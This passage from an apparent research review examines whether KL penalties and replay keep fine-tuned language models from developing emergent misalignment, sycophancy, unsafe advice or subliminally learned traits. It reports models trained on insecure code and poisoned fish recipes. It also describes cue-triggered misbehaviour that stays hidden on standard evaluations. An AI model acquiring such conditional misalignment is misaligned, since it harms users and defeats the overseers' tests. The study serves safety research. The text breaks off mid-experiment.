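Here the researchers controlled how much the outputs changed instead of only observing it, and forgetting fell. But the test relied on a task with many equally good answers. Developers have some of that freedom with written answers, since they can often choose wording close to what the original model would have produced. If the damage to the model's character comes from the content of the answers, as with insecure code, rewording them will probably not help much.

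### Weaker results in other language models

Some later work assumes the relation holds. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, uses the average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting. Two groups that checked the relation in other language models found less support for it.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured the average drop in accuracy on the tasks they had not trained on. For the two smallest models, they also estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Across those two models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL explains about 27% of the variation in the drop.

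Much of even that agreement comes from reinforcement learning, which had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every case. The other two methods were supervised, one using answers from a much larger Llama model and the other using the model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL forgot less. For instance, a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on general knowledge lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39 but 28.9 points at a KL of 48. However, fitting a single line through all the runs could hide a relation within each task, because KL rose above 1,000 on the arithmetic puzzle and stayed below 50 on general knowledge.

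Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, did separate the training sets. They fine-tuned models on invented news stories or on biomedical documents, and correlated the KL per token on those documents with the loss of skill at following instructions and at mathematics:

| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss on instructions | Correlation with loss on mathematics |
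|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation rests on only six runs, so the negative signs are weak evidence against a positive relation. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. The table is compatible with no relation or a moderate positive one, but it makes a relation as tight as the one in the image network unlikely for these models.

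All three studies mainly measured capabilities. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction-following, and only one of them, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, comes close to measuring character. Two of the five tests in Chen and colleagues' average concern safety, but the average mixes them with mathematics and general knowledge. Picking up a bad habit also differs from losing a skill, and forward KL is less sensitive to it than reverse KL is. Forward KL's success at predicting forgetting may therefore not carry over to a model that has begun to give dangerous advice.

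One result in the document study bears indirectly on character. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each chat model with the version that existed before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most in post-training, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. A chat model's character also comes largely from post-training, so it could be fragile in the same way, but they did not test this.

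### Unsafe advice and sycophancy

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined character itself in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, comparing models' loss on harmful training data with their answers on other subjects. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, the better a model had learned the harmful data, the more misaligned it was elsewhere. They then looked for exceptions by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or rose and fell in cycles. Among runs that had learned the advice equally well, none was clearly better behaved elsewhere. The few apparent exceptions shrank as the researchers sampled more answers, as noise would.

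Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, expressed this pattern as a formula. They fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models, a Llama, an OLMo and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. The training answers either gave unsafe advice, on either medicine or extreme sports, or were sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user believed, on either law or medicine. After each run they asked the model new questions on the training subject and on four or five others, such as cooking, home repairs or personal finance, and used a judge model to count the answers that showed the trait. They varied the learning rate for every model. For the largest Qwen they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it, the batch size and the form of regularization.

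Plotted directly, such rates would give a curve, because neither can go below 0% or above 100%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore converted each rate with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a given share of a normal distribution lies. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. On this scale the points fell close to a straight line:

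$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the in-domain rate and $p_{\text{out}}$ the out-of-domain rate. For a worked conversion, take a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, typical of unsafe advice, and an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5, chosen for illustration. If 90% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, and the right-hand side is $-0.5+0.6\times1.28=0.27$. Converting back gives an out-of-domain rate of 61%. At an in-domain rate of 50% the same line predicts 31% elsewhere, and at 10% it predicts 10%.

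In the paper's main analysis, which pools all five models, $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of training and test subjects. This slightly overstates the fit, because the learning rates ranged from $10^{-8}$, which leaves a model practically unchanged, to $10^{-2}$. Points spread over such a wide range will produce a high $R^2$ even if the line is only roughly right in the middle.

In a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth from its in-domain rates. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points for both traits. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, so guessing the held-out model's average every time would have been more accurate.

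OLMo was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Predictions of its unsafe cooking advice from the other models' runs had an $R^2$ of −6.81, partly because its rate on cooking hardly varied and left little to predict. A developer who relied on a line fitted to other models would have overestimated how much OLMo's rate of unsafe medical advice rises with its rate of unsafe sports advice. For another model, such a line could underestimate the rise, so it seems wise to fit the line on the model to be released.

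On the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, the main judge classified 25.4% as unsafe, while the standard scoring for emergent misalignment classified 4.3% as misaligned. Despite this large difference, the relation between the rates in the two subjects was close to linear under both, with $R^2$ between about 0.90 and 0.97.

The bigger limitation is that the unsafe-advice tests are all requests for advice. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), misalignment carries over between subjects more easily than between types of task. Models fine-tuned on misaligned tutoring were far more misaligned as tutors, whatever the subject, than models fine-tuned on misaligned critiques. Medical advice and home-repair advice differ only in subject, but writing Python functions and answering a bored user are also different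 types of task, so we shouldn't expect a line fitted on advice to hold between them.

### Learning less or spreading less

Training can lower the out-of-domain rate in two ways. The model can learn less of the trait, which moves it down the same line, or the line can become flatter, so that a fully learned trait spreads less. The first way is of little use to a developer who needs the trait on the task.

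The regularization that Mukherjee and colleagues tested mostly did the first. In the largest Qwen, trained on unsafe medical advice, they varied the rank of LoRA from 1 to 256 and compared it with training all the weights. The slope changed by at most 0.13 for any of the five test subjects. The same was true when they varied the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In the worked example, lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.47 would reduce the out-of-domain rate from 61% to 54% at an in-domain rate of 90%. That is a modest gain, even though it assumes the largest difference they found.

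Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and this Qwen has 48. In all ten pairs of subjects, the slope for unsafe advice was lower when only the last three layers could change than when all of them could, with a median difference of 0.28. Across the five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

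A flatter line doesn't lower the out-of-domain rate at every point. If the slope in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.32 and the intercept stays the same, the out-of-domain rate drops from 61% to 46% at an in-domain rate of 90%, but rises from 10% to 18% at an in-domain rate of 10%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared runs directly. They paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three, provided their in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. Where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the training subject, the median difference was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower rate in 94% of the comparisons.

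For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the out-of-domain rate roughly equaled the in-domain rate, so a model that flattered users in 80% of its answers about the law would also do so in about 80% of its answers about money. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, as if every subject belonged to the training domain. Training the last layers therefore doesn't protect character in general, even if it works for unsafe advice.

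It is also unclear why the method works there. When the researchers added a direction for unsafe advice to the activations of an otherwise unchanged model, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope showed no trend with depth. This does not support the explanation that unsafe behavior in general depends on earlier layers, which the method leaves alone.

### From correlation to a penalty

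Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments can't establish that a KL penalty on task inputs would also only move a model down its line, as it did in the toy model with two weights. LoRA and weight decay both act on the weights, and none of the runs used a penalty on the model's outputs. The two kinds of constraint may behave differently, since in the image network the change in outputs predicted forgetting far better than the size of the change in weights.

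Weight decay was also a very mild test. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the weights toward zero, not toward their original values. The basic run had 2,048 examples in batches of 16, or 128 steps. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, even the strongest decay tested, 0.1, would shrink the weights by about 0.013% over the run, so it is unsurprising that the slope didn't change. LoRA is the more informative case because rank 1 severely restricts how the weights can change.

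A correlation across runs supports a forecast for another run of the same kind. If only the learning rate differs, a lower in-domain rate probably means a lower out-of-domain rate, and a developer can use the line to estimate how much lower. A penalty changes what training optimizes, so the correlation may no longer hold. Training could keep the outputs close to the original on task prompts while behavior elsewhere continues to drift. The penalized runs would then lie above the line, and a developer who relied on a small KL on the task would underestimate the change elsewhere. The runs could also lie below the line, if the penalty suppressed a general shift in character more than the habits specific to the task. A developer can't determine from the existing points which of these will happen.

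The fair comparison is between a penalized and an unpenalized model with the same in-domain rate, as in the test of the layers. If their out-of-domain rates are also equal, the developer could have gotten the same protection by training for less time.

The experiments that did add or remove a penalty have given mixed results so far, mostly on capabilities. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty and found little difference in forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. However, there was little forgetting to prevent. With the penalty, the larger Llama and Qwen models lost less than half a point on other tasks in five of six cases. In the sixth, the larger Llama trained to follow instructions lost 3.4 points, so the penalty seems to have mattered where there was some forgetting to reduce.

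Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, chose newer and more varied tasks, on which reinforcement learning did cause substantial forgetting. They trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. A KL penalty on the current task failed to reduce forgetting of the earlier ones and slowed the learning of new ones. They argue that it could help only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old, and prove a bound for a penalty on the old prompts instead. If scores on an old task range over $B$, answers have at most $H$ tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average forward KL per token on that task's prompts, then

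$$|\text{change in average score}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}.$$

If scores range from 0 to 1, answers are at most 500 tokens long and the KL is 0.0001 per token, the average score can't fall by more than 0.16.

In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, the same penalty helped one model and not another. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen on the news stories lowered its mathematics score from 37 to 24, but with the penalty the score fell only to 36. The penalty also reduced the model's gain on questions about the news from 18 points to 11, which looks like a tradeoff where less learning brings less forgetting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty slightly reduced learning, yet instruction-following fell from 85 to 65, compared with 68 after plain fine-tuning. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

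To find out whether penalizing divergence from the original model on task inputs protects character elsewhere, someone has to fine-tune a model on data known to damage its character, with and without the penalty, and question both versions on other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues ran this kind of test for emergent misalignment.

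## Experiments with the penalty on task inputs

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of bad examples, with and without a KL penalty of weight $\lambda = 0.1$. One set was the insecure code from the original experiment, and the other three contained answers with subtly harmful advice on law, medicine or security. Each run made a single pass over 5,400 examples with LoRA. The penalty compared the new model's token probabilities with the original's only on the training data, so it never covered a prompt from outside the task.

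They measured general misalignment with the eight standard questions, each in three formats, and the in-domain rate with 30 questions held out from the same dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers with the usual thresholds.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
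| Medical advice | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

With the penalty, general misalignment fell by 90% to 92%, but in-domain misalignment fell by only 31% to 62%. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which general misalignment fell by 86% to 100% and in-domain misalignment by 41% to 76%.

With the penalty, the measured rate of general misalignment was 1.58%, which is the strongest evidence that a penalty on task inputs can protect character elsewhere. The density-ratio bound gives no guarantee here. The toy model with two weights predicts a rate of about 14%, because its penalty shrinks both outputs by the same factor and bad medical advice fell by 31%.

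### Why the general rate fell further

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. The models trained without the penalty were often incoherent. On medical questions, 32% of their answers failed the coherence test, compared with 4% for models trained with the penalty. If the published rates are shares of all answers, as the definitions suggest, the penalty reduced the misaligned share of coherent medical answers from 76% to 37%. That is a reduction of about half, compared with less than a third in the raw rates. With the same correction, in-domain misalignment fell by 51% to 77% across the four datasets, and general misalignment fell by 92% to 94%.

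Rates near zero also fall by a larger proportion than rates near one half when the underlying tendency shifts by the same amount. But even the probit line, with its typical slope of 0.6 for unsafe advice, would predict general misalignment in about 8% of coherent answers after medical training, five times the rate Kaczér and colleagues measured.

Their sweep of penalty weights comes close to the fair comparison, which is between models that have learned the bad behavior equally well:

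| $\lambda$ | Code, general | Code, in-domain | Medical, general | Medical, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01% | 51.60% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.00% | 6.60% |

At $\lambda=0.01$, the code model wrote bad code as often as the unpenalized model, but its general misalignment was nearly three quarters lower. The same holds among coherent answers. On medical advice, $\lambda=0.03$ roughly halved the general rate without changing the in-domain rate, although the in-domain rate among coherent answers fell from 76% to 66%. The tradeoff was less favorable for law and security. At $\lambda=0.01$, the legal model's general rate was 23.5%, barely below the 25.3% without the penalty, and getting it under 3% meant losing more than half of the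 in-domain effect.

The code result needs some caution because a control model trained on secure code also gave misaligned answers to 1.34% of the general questions and incoherent answers to 11%. The penalized models were below both figures, so the penalty probably reduced some general damage from training on code as well as any change of character. That explanation doesn't work for the other three datasets, where the controls gave misaligned answers to at most 0.33% of the general questions.

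Timing may be one reason why a penalty on medical prompts reduces bad behavior elsewhere more than on medical prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appears late, when the model has almost finished learning the task. A weak penalty that mainly prevents the last stretch of learning would then remove the general misalignment first. If so, stopping the unpenalized run earlier might work just as well, but Kaczér and colleagues did not include that comparison. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data, however, early stopping avoided a spread to untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

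The toy model may also be too simple in a way that matters. It has a single output on the task, while a language model computes a probability for every possible token at every position. Suppose the task prompts have a second output, equal to the shared weight $a$, that the task loss ignores. It might represent the relative probabilities of words that the training answer doesn't use. A KL penalty covers this output too, so with $s=3$ the loss becomes

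$$\tfrac12(3a+b-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[(3a+b)^2+a^2\right].$$

Its minimum is at $a=0$ and $b=1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the model keeps 91% of the task effect and shows no change elsewhere. A general shift in character would leave traces in the task outputs that the task doesn't require, and the penalty would remove them. Gradient descent approaches this minimum slowly, as it did with a weak penalty elsewhere, so a short run would get only part of the benefit. This is a conjecture about real networks, but it fits the sweep better than a fixed share does.

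None of the measurement problems seems large enough to overturn the result. Each figure comes from one run, but the paper reports the penalized legal model twice at the same weight, with general rates of 2.21% and 2.96%. This suggests noise of less than one percentage point, compared with a fall of more than 20 points. The general and in-domain questions differ in how easily they draw out a bad answer, so the exact ratio between the two falls means little. Some "general" answers may also be in-domain, as when a model trained on risky financial advice is asked how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives this example and counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if its subject lies outside the training domain. Kaczér and colleagues did not apply such a filter, and a model trained on bad legal advice might well answer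 the same question with bad legal advice.

### What the penalty costs

A developer with harmless data wants the model to learn the task fully, so it is a drawback if the penalty suppresses the trained behavior on task inputs. Kaczér and colleagues built an extreme case from algebra problems in which the operators have changed their meanings. For example, if plus and times swap meanings, $(4+2)\times(4\div2)-2$ equals 8 instead of the usual 10. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 30% of such problems after plain fine-tuning and none with the penalty. On two harder versions, the plain model solved 34% and 38%, while the penalized model solved 1% and 0%. On problems with ordinary operators, the penalized model did better than the plain one, at 48% against 37%.

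A failure this complete is surprising at $\lambda=0.1$. The paper doesn't specify the direction of its KL, but if the penalty was forward KL, the softer label still gives the new answer a probability of 91% at each token. Over ten tokens that the original model would almost never write, the joint probability falls to 39%, which isn't low enough to explain a score of zero. Perhaps one pass over the data was too short for the penalized model, or the penalty was stronger in practice than its weight would suggest.

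Learning something new doesn't always conflict with the penalty. On reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model matched none of the expected answers. Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6%, and penalized fine-tuning raised it to 44.6%. The penalty probably didn't hinder learning here because the original model had no firm habit in Faroese comparable to its habit of reading a plus sign as addition. If so, the penalty would hinder learning most on tasks that contradict what the model already does confidently, including any task meant to change its manner.

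In reinforcement learning on school arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved less as the penalty weight increased. Its score rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a weight of 0.1, and to 78% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1.0, it fell from 66% to 61%.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the same training data. It adds to the loss the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer. It barely helped. After medical training, the general rate was 20.2%, compared with 19.8% for no defense, and it stayed between 20% and 22% as the weight rose from 0.01 to 1. But the in-domain rate didn't change either, on any dataset. Since the penalty didn't interfere with the task at all, it was probably too weak to constrain anything, and much larger weights could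 still produce a different result.

### Harmless training data

Most developers don't train on insecure code or bad advice. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning on ordinary data, including school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured character by asking questions about the "Dark Triad" (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and recording the probability that the model chose the answer typical of the trait.

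Models trained with the KL penalty showed no statistically significant drift at any amount of training. This result is less impressive because there was little damage for the penalty to prevent. Models trained without it drifted clearly only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With less data, most of their changes stayed within the margin of error, and training on legal reasoning produced less drift than training on mathematics. Scores on truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias were mostly stable with every method.

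It is also unclear whether the penalty kept those runs stable. Its weight was 0.001, which in the softer-label calculation lowers the target for the desired answer only from 100% to 99.9%. The paper's formula also puts a minus sign before the penalty, so minimizing the loss would reward departures from the original model, though this is presumably a misprint. Either the code scaled the penalty in a way that made it much stronger, or something else kept the runs stable.

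The results for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, were different. Averaged over all amounts of training on school mathematics, five kinds of jailbreak succeeded 11.5% of the time against the KL-penalized model and 8.5% against the plainly fine-tuned one. The penalized model scored worst of the six methods, and the 95% intervals (plus or minus 1.6 and 1.2 points) don't overlap. On the other three datasets it did slightly better than plain fine-tuning, by less than a point each time, well within the error. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that KL slowed the growth of vulnerability as training continued. That is hard to reconcile with the average on mathematics, especially since they found all six methods about equally vulnerable early on. A model can evidently keep its answers to personality questions and still become easier to jailbreak.

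A broader test gives a more moderate verdict. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned chat models on mathematics and programming problems and measured 15 aspects of their behavior, among them refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, toxicity and power-seeking. For two 3-billion-parameter models, a Qwen and a Llama, they added reverse KL to the loss at three strengths. Across 112 combinations of model, dataset and measure, they tested which changes were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of five points and which had clearly shifted:

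| Weight of the penalty | Average change | Clearly shifted | Equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average drift but left 13 measures clearly changed. A weight of 0.05, fifty times the 0.001 used in *Objective Matters*, reduced the drift by only 9%. The two studies measured different things and may scale the penalty differently, but this small reduction is another reason to doubt that a weight of 0.001 did much.

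Elcock and colleagues also found that fine-tuning without a penalty improved about as many measures as it worsened, and that the penalty undid improvements along with damage. The penalty will therefore tend to preserve the original model's bad habits. Unlike the activation penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the output penalty had a visible effect inside the model. In the Qwen model trained on mathematics, the internal separation between prompts that should and shouldn't lead to a refusal shrank to 87% of its original size with the weakest penalty, but only to 92% with the stronger ones.

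Their checkpoints don't support early stopping as a substitute, because much of the drift was already present by the time the model had learned the task. The Qwen model trained on mathematics had lost 7.4 points on an instruction-following test by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the end. This milder drift from training on harmless examples seems to begin early, although emergent misalignment from training on bad examples may appear late, as Schreiber and Goldstein found.

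### Hidden traits in the training data

Subliminal learning is a demanding test for a task penalty, because the trait isn't visible in the training data and researchers look for it on unrelated prompts. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teacher models that preferred a particular animal wrote either the usual number sequences or worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers then measured the probability that the student model's answer to a question about favorite animals began with the teacher's animal.

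The KL penalty is forward KL, summed over the tokens of the training answers, so it covers number sequences or mathematics but none of the questions about animals. Liminal training gives this penalty a weight of 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then reduces it linearly to zero. On number sequences, the animal's probability rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points after plain fine-tuning and 0.2 with the penalty. On mathematics, it rose by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it, while accuracy improved by almost the same amount (23.0 points without and 22.2 with).

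Those averages include many animals that hardly transferred at all, so some individual effects were much larger. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, plain training on number sequences raised "eagle" from 0.5% to 52%, and with the penalty it stayed at 0.5%. The penalty failed worst in Gemma 3 4B trained on mathematics from a wolf-loving teacher, where "wolf" rose from 3% to 57% with plain fine-tuning and still reached 23% with the penalty. The penalty reduced learning most in Llama 3 8B, where accuracy rose by 27.5 points, compared with 34.8 under plain training.

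Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested constant penalty weights from 0.0001 to 10 in three of the models. As they lowered the weight, mathematical accuracy recovered first and leveled off while the probability of the animal was still rising. Moderate weights therefore kept most of the learning and blocked much of the trait. The simple version of the toy model fails here as well, because it implies a fixed ratio between the two. In this setting, stopping training early was no substitute for the penalty, since it did not prevent the trait, although those runs usually ended after about one pass through the data.

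When the penalty acts seems to matter as much as its strength. The clearest figures come from an experiment with a visible trait, in which GPT-4.1-nano wrote its mathematics solutions in French. The researchers trained the smallest Qwen on them and then asked it 100 ordinary questions in English:

| Training | Answers in French | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.6% | 59.1% |
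| KL in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| KL in the first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant KL | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| KL in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The 5.5% at the start comes from occasional answers in other languages and from errors by the language detector. Applying the penalty only during the first pass kept most of the mathematics and almost none of the French. The gradient argument may explain why. Holding the task outputs in place also holds the weights in place when the model is near its original weights, but not once it has moved far away. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

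A late penalty may reduce the use of French more than it appears to in the table. The French figures are averages over all of training, so a run that behaved like plain fine-tuning for two passes and then stopped using French entirely would still score about 50%. The late penalty's 39.1% is therefore compatible with removing the trait completely. Its low accuracy of 42.0% is a better reason to apply the penalty early.

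In one of the paper's examples, the penalized model solves a test problem in English too. The penalty suppressed the style but not the skill, and it did so on the task as well as elsewhere. That suits a developer who never wanted the French, but not one who wants the model to behave differently on the task and as before on everything else. The evidence is also limited to preferences and style, since the researchers could not reliably transfer misalignment in the same way.

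Two months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reported what looks like the opposite. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time if all its weights could change, and 87% of the time under LoRA of rank 1. Penalties on the size of the weight changes also strengthened the trait. (The same experiments correct Nief and colleagues' finding of a peak at an intermediate rank, which came from using one learning rate for every rank. When Feng's team tuned the learning rate separately, the lowest ranks transferred most, and with 500,000 examples full fine-tuning transferred the trait too.)

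Most of this work concerns constraints on weights, and the toy model shows why these can have different effects from a penalty on outputs. The smallest weight change that achieves the task mainly uses the shared weight, so favoring small changes also favors learning that spreads to other inputs, whereas a penalty on outputs doesn't favor small weight changes.

Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment with a constraint closer to a KL penalty. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another and has a coefficient $\beta$ that sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the original. They trained a small OLMo model on pairs of answers selected because a prompt about loving owls made the preferred answer relatively more likely. At $\beta=0.02$ the model barely acquired the preference for owls, and raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened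 the preference for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. However, they reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the most transfer while the model remained coherent, so their figures show how much of a trait a model can acquire under a given constraint. Yanagisawa and colleagues added the penalty to a fixed recipe, which is closer to what a developer would do. Both results can be right, and together they suggest checking for unwanted traits again whenever the learning rate changes.

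### Prompts between the task and everything else

None of these studies trained a model to flatter users on one subject and then tested whether a KL penalty confined the flattery to that subject. Sycophancy would be a hard test because, in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, it spread to other subjects at nearly its full rate regardless of which layers they trained.

The more serious gap is in the results for prompts that carry cues from the training data, such as its format, its system prompt or a passing mention of its subject. Kaczér and colleagues asked their general questions in three formats but reported only the average across them, and the other studies used standard questions with no deliberate link to the training data. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the medical model trained with the penalty still gave misaligned answers to 36% of medical questions, against 1.6% of general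 ones. If a user mentions a prescription while asking for help with a family quarrel, the rate of misaligned answers could be close to either figure.

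## Replay and the prompts it leaves uncovered

Replay can leave a similar gap, which researchers have measured by repeating the standard questions with cues from the bad training data. Without such cues, replay does very well. Dubiński and colleagues note that the most effective defense Kaczér's team compared was a form of replay that mixed in general instruction data, using examples that an aligned model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not. Dubiński's team studied what problems can remain when a model gets a clean score on the standard questions.

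### How a model can satisfy both sets of examples

Suppose every harmful training prompt has a feature that no replayed prompt has, such as a request for Python code. Write $c(x)=1$ for prompts with the feature and $c(x)=0$ for the rest. A model that follows the rule

$$\pi(\cdot\mid x)=\begin{cases}\text{the new behavior} & \text{if } c(x)=1,\\ \pi_0(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if } c(x)=0\end{cases}$$

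minimizes the task loss and the replay loss at the same time. The two sets of examples never conflict, so the developer doesn't have to give up some of the task to preserve old behavior, as with a KL penalty on task inputs. This is the main attraction of replay.

But neither loss has a term for prompts that have the feature and ask about something else, such as a question about making money with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Under the rule above, the model treats that prompt like a coding request and shows any bad disposition it learned from the code. Other rules fit the training data equally well, including one under which the model misbehaves only when a user wants actual code, so the data doesn't determine which rule the model learns.

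The toy model, with its shared weight $a$ and task-specific weight $b$, can show what to expect if we add a third kind of prompt. Let a cue from the training data activate a share $\kappa$ of the task-specific habit, so that

$$f_{\text{cued}} = sa+\kappa b.$$

Replaying the original model's own answers acts as a penalty on the output elsewhere. With $s=3$ and $\kappa=0.3$ (a number chosen for illustration), training ends here:

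| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Task output | Ordinary prompts | Cued prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without replay | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| With replay | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

Replay lowers both outputs that the developer wants to keep at zero, cutting the cued one by two thirds. But it also makes the task-specific weight ten times as large, so the difference between the outputs on cued and ordinary prompts grows from 0.03 to 0.30. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would see complete success. The same reasoning applies to an explicit KL penalty on the replayed prompts, which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues have compared with replay.

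Dubiński and colleagues explain their results similarly. They suggest that a model lowers its training loss partly by shifting its general tendencies and partly by learning tendencies that depend on features such as code templates. Replay reduces the general shift but does not necessarily remove the tendencies that depend on those features.

### Poisoned fish

In the first experiment, the researchers had a language model write recipes for 3,000 dishes with fish or seafood and 3,000 without. The recipes without fish were ordinary. Each fish recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod or a pinch of hemlock powder on an anchovy pizza. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Harmful and harmless examples had the same form, and only the presence of fish or seafood predicted which recipes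 were poisonous.

They then asked each of the eight standard questions in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions and did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the question was which historical guests to invite to a seafood dinner.

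Those three questions are selected examples, and with 100 answers per question, even the highest rate is only about nine bad answers. The harmless recipes also contained the damage less well in GPT-4.1 than in the other model. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, and these became more common as that share rose.

No mixture included a safe fish recipe, so the data had no counterexamples to the association between fish and harm. A developer who replays old examples chosen without regard to the task could easily lack counterexamples too, because the replayed prompts will rarely resemble the task inputs.

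### Insecure code and ordinary chat

The second experiment is closer to replay as developers use it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with GPT-4.1's answers to ordinary requests for help, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the result. For GPT-4.1 these were its own old answers, and for GPT-4o they came from a closely related model. The researchers asked the standard questions with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. They trained three models for each mixture, with different random seeds:

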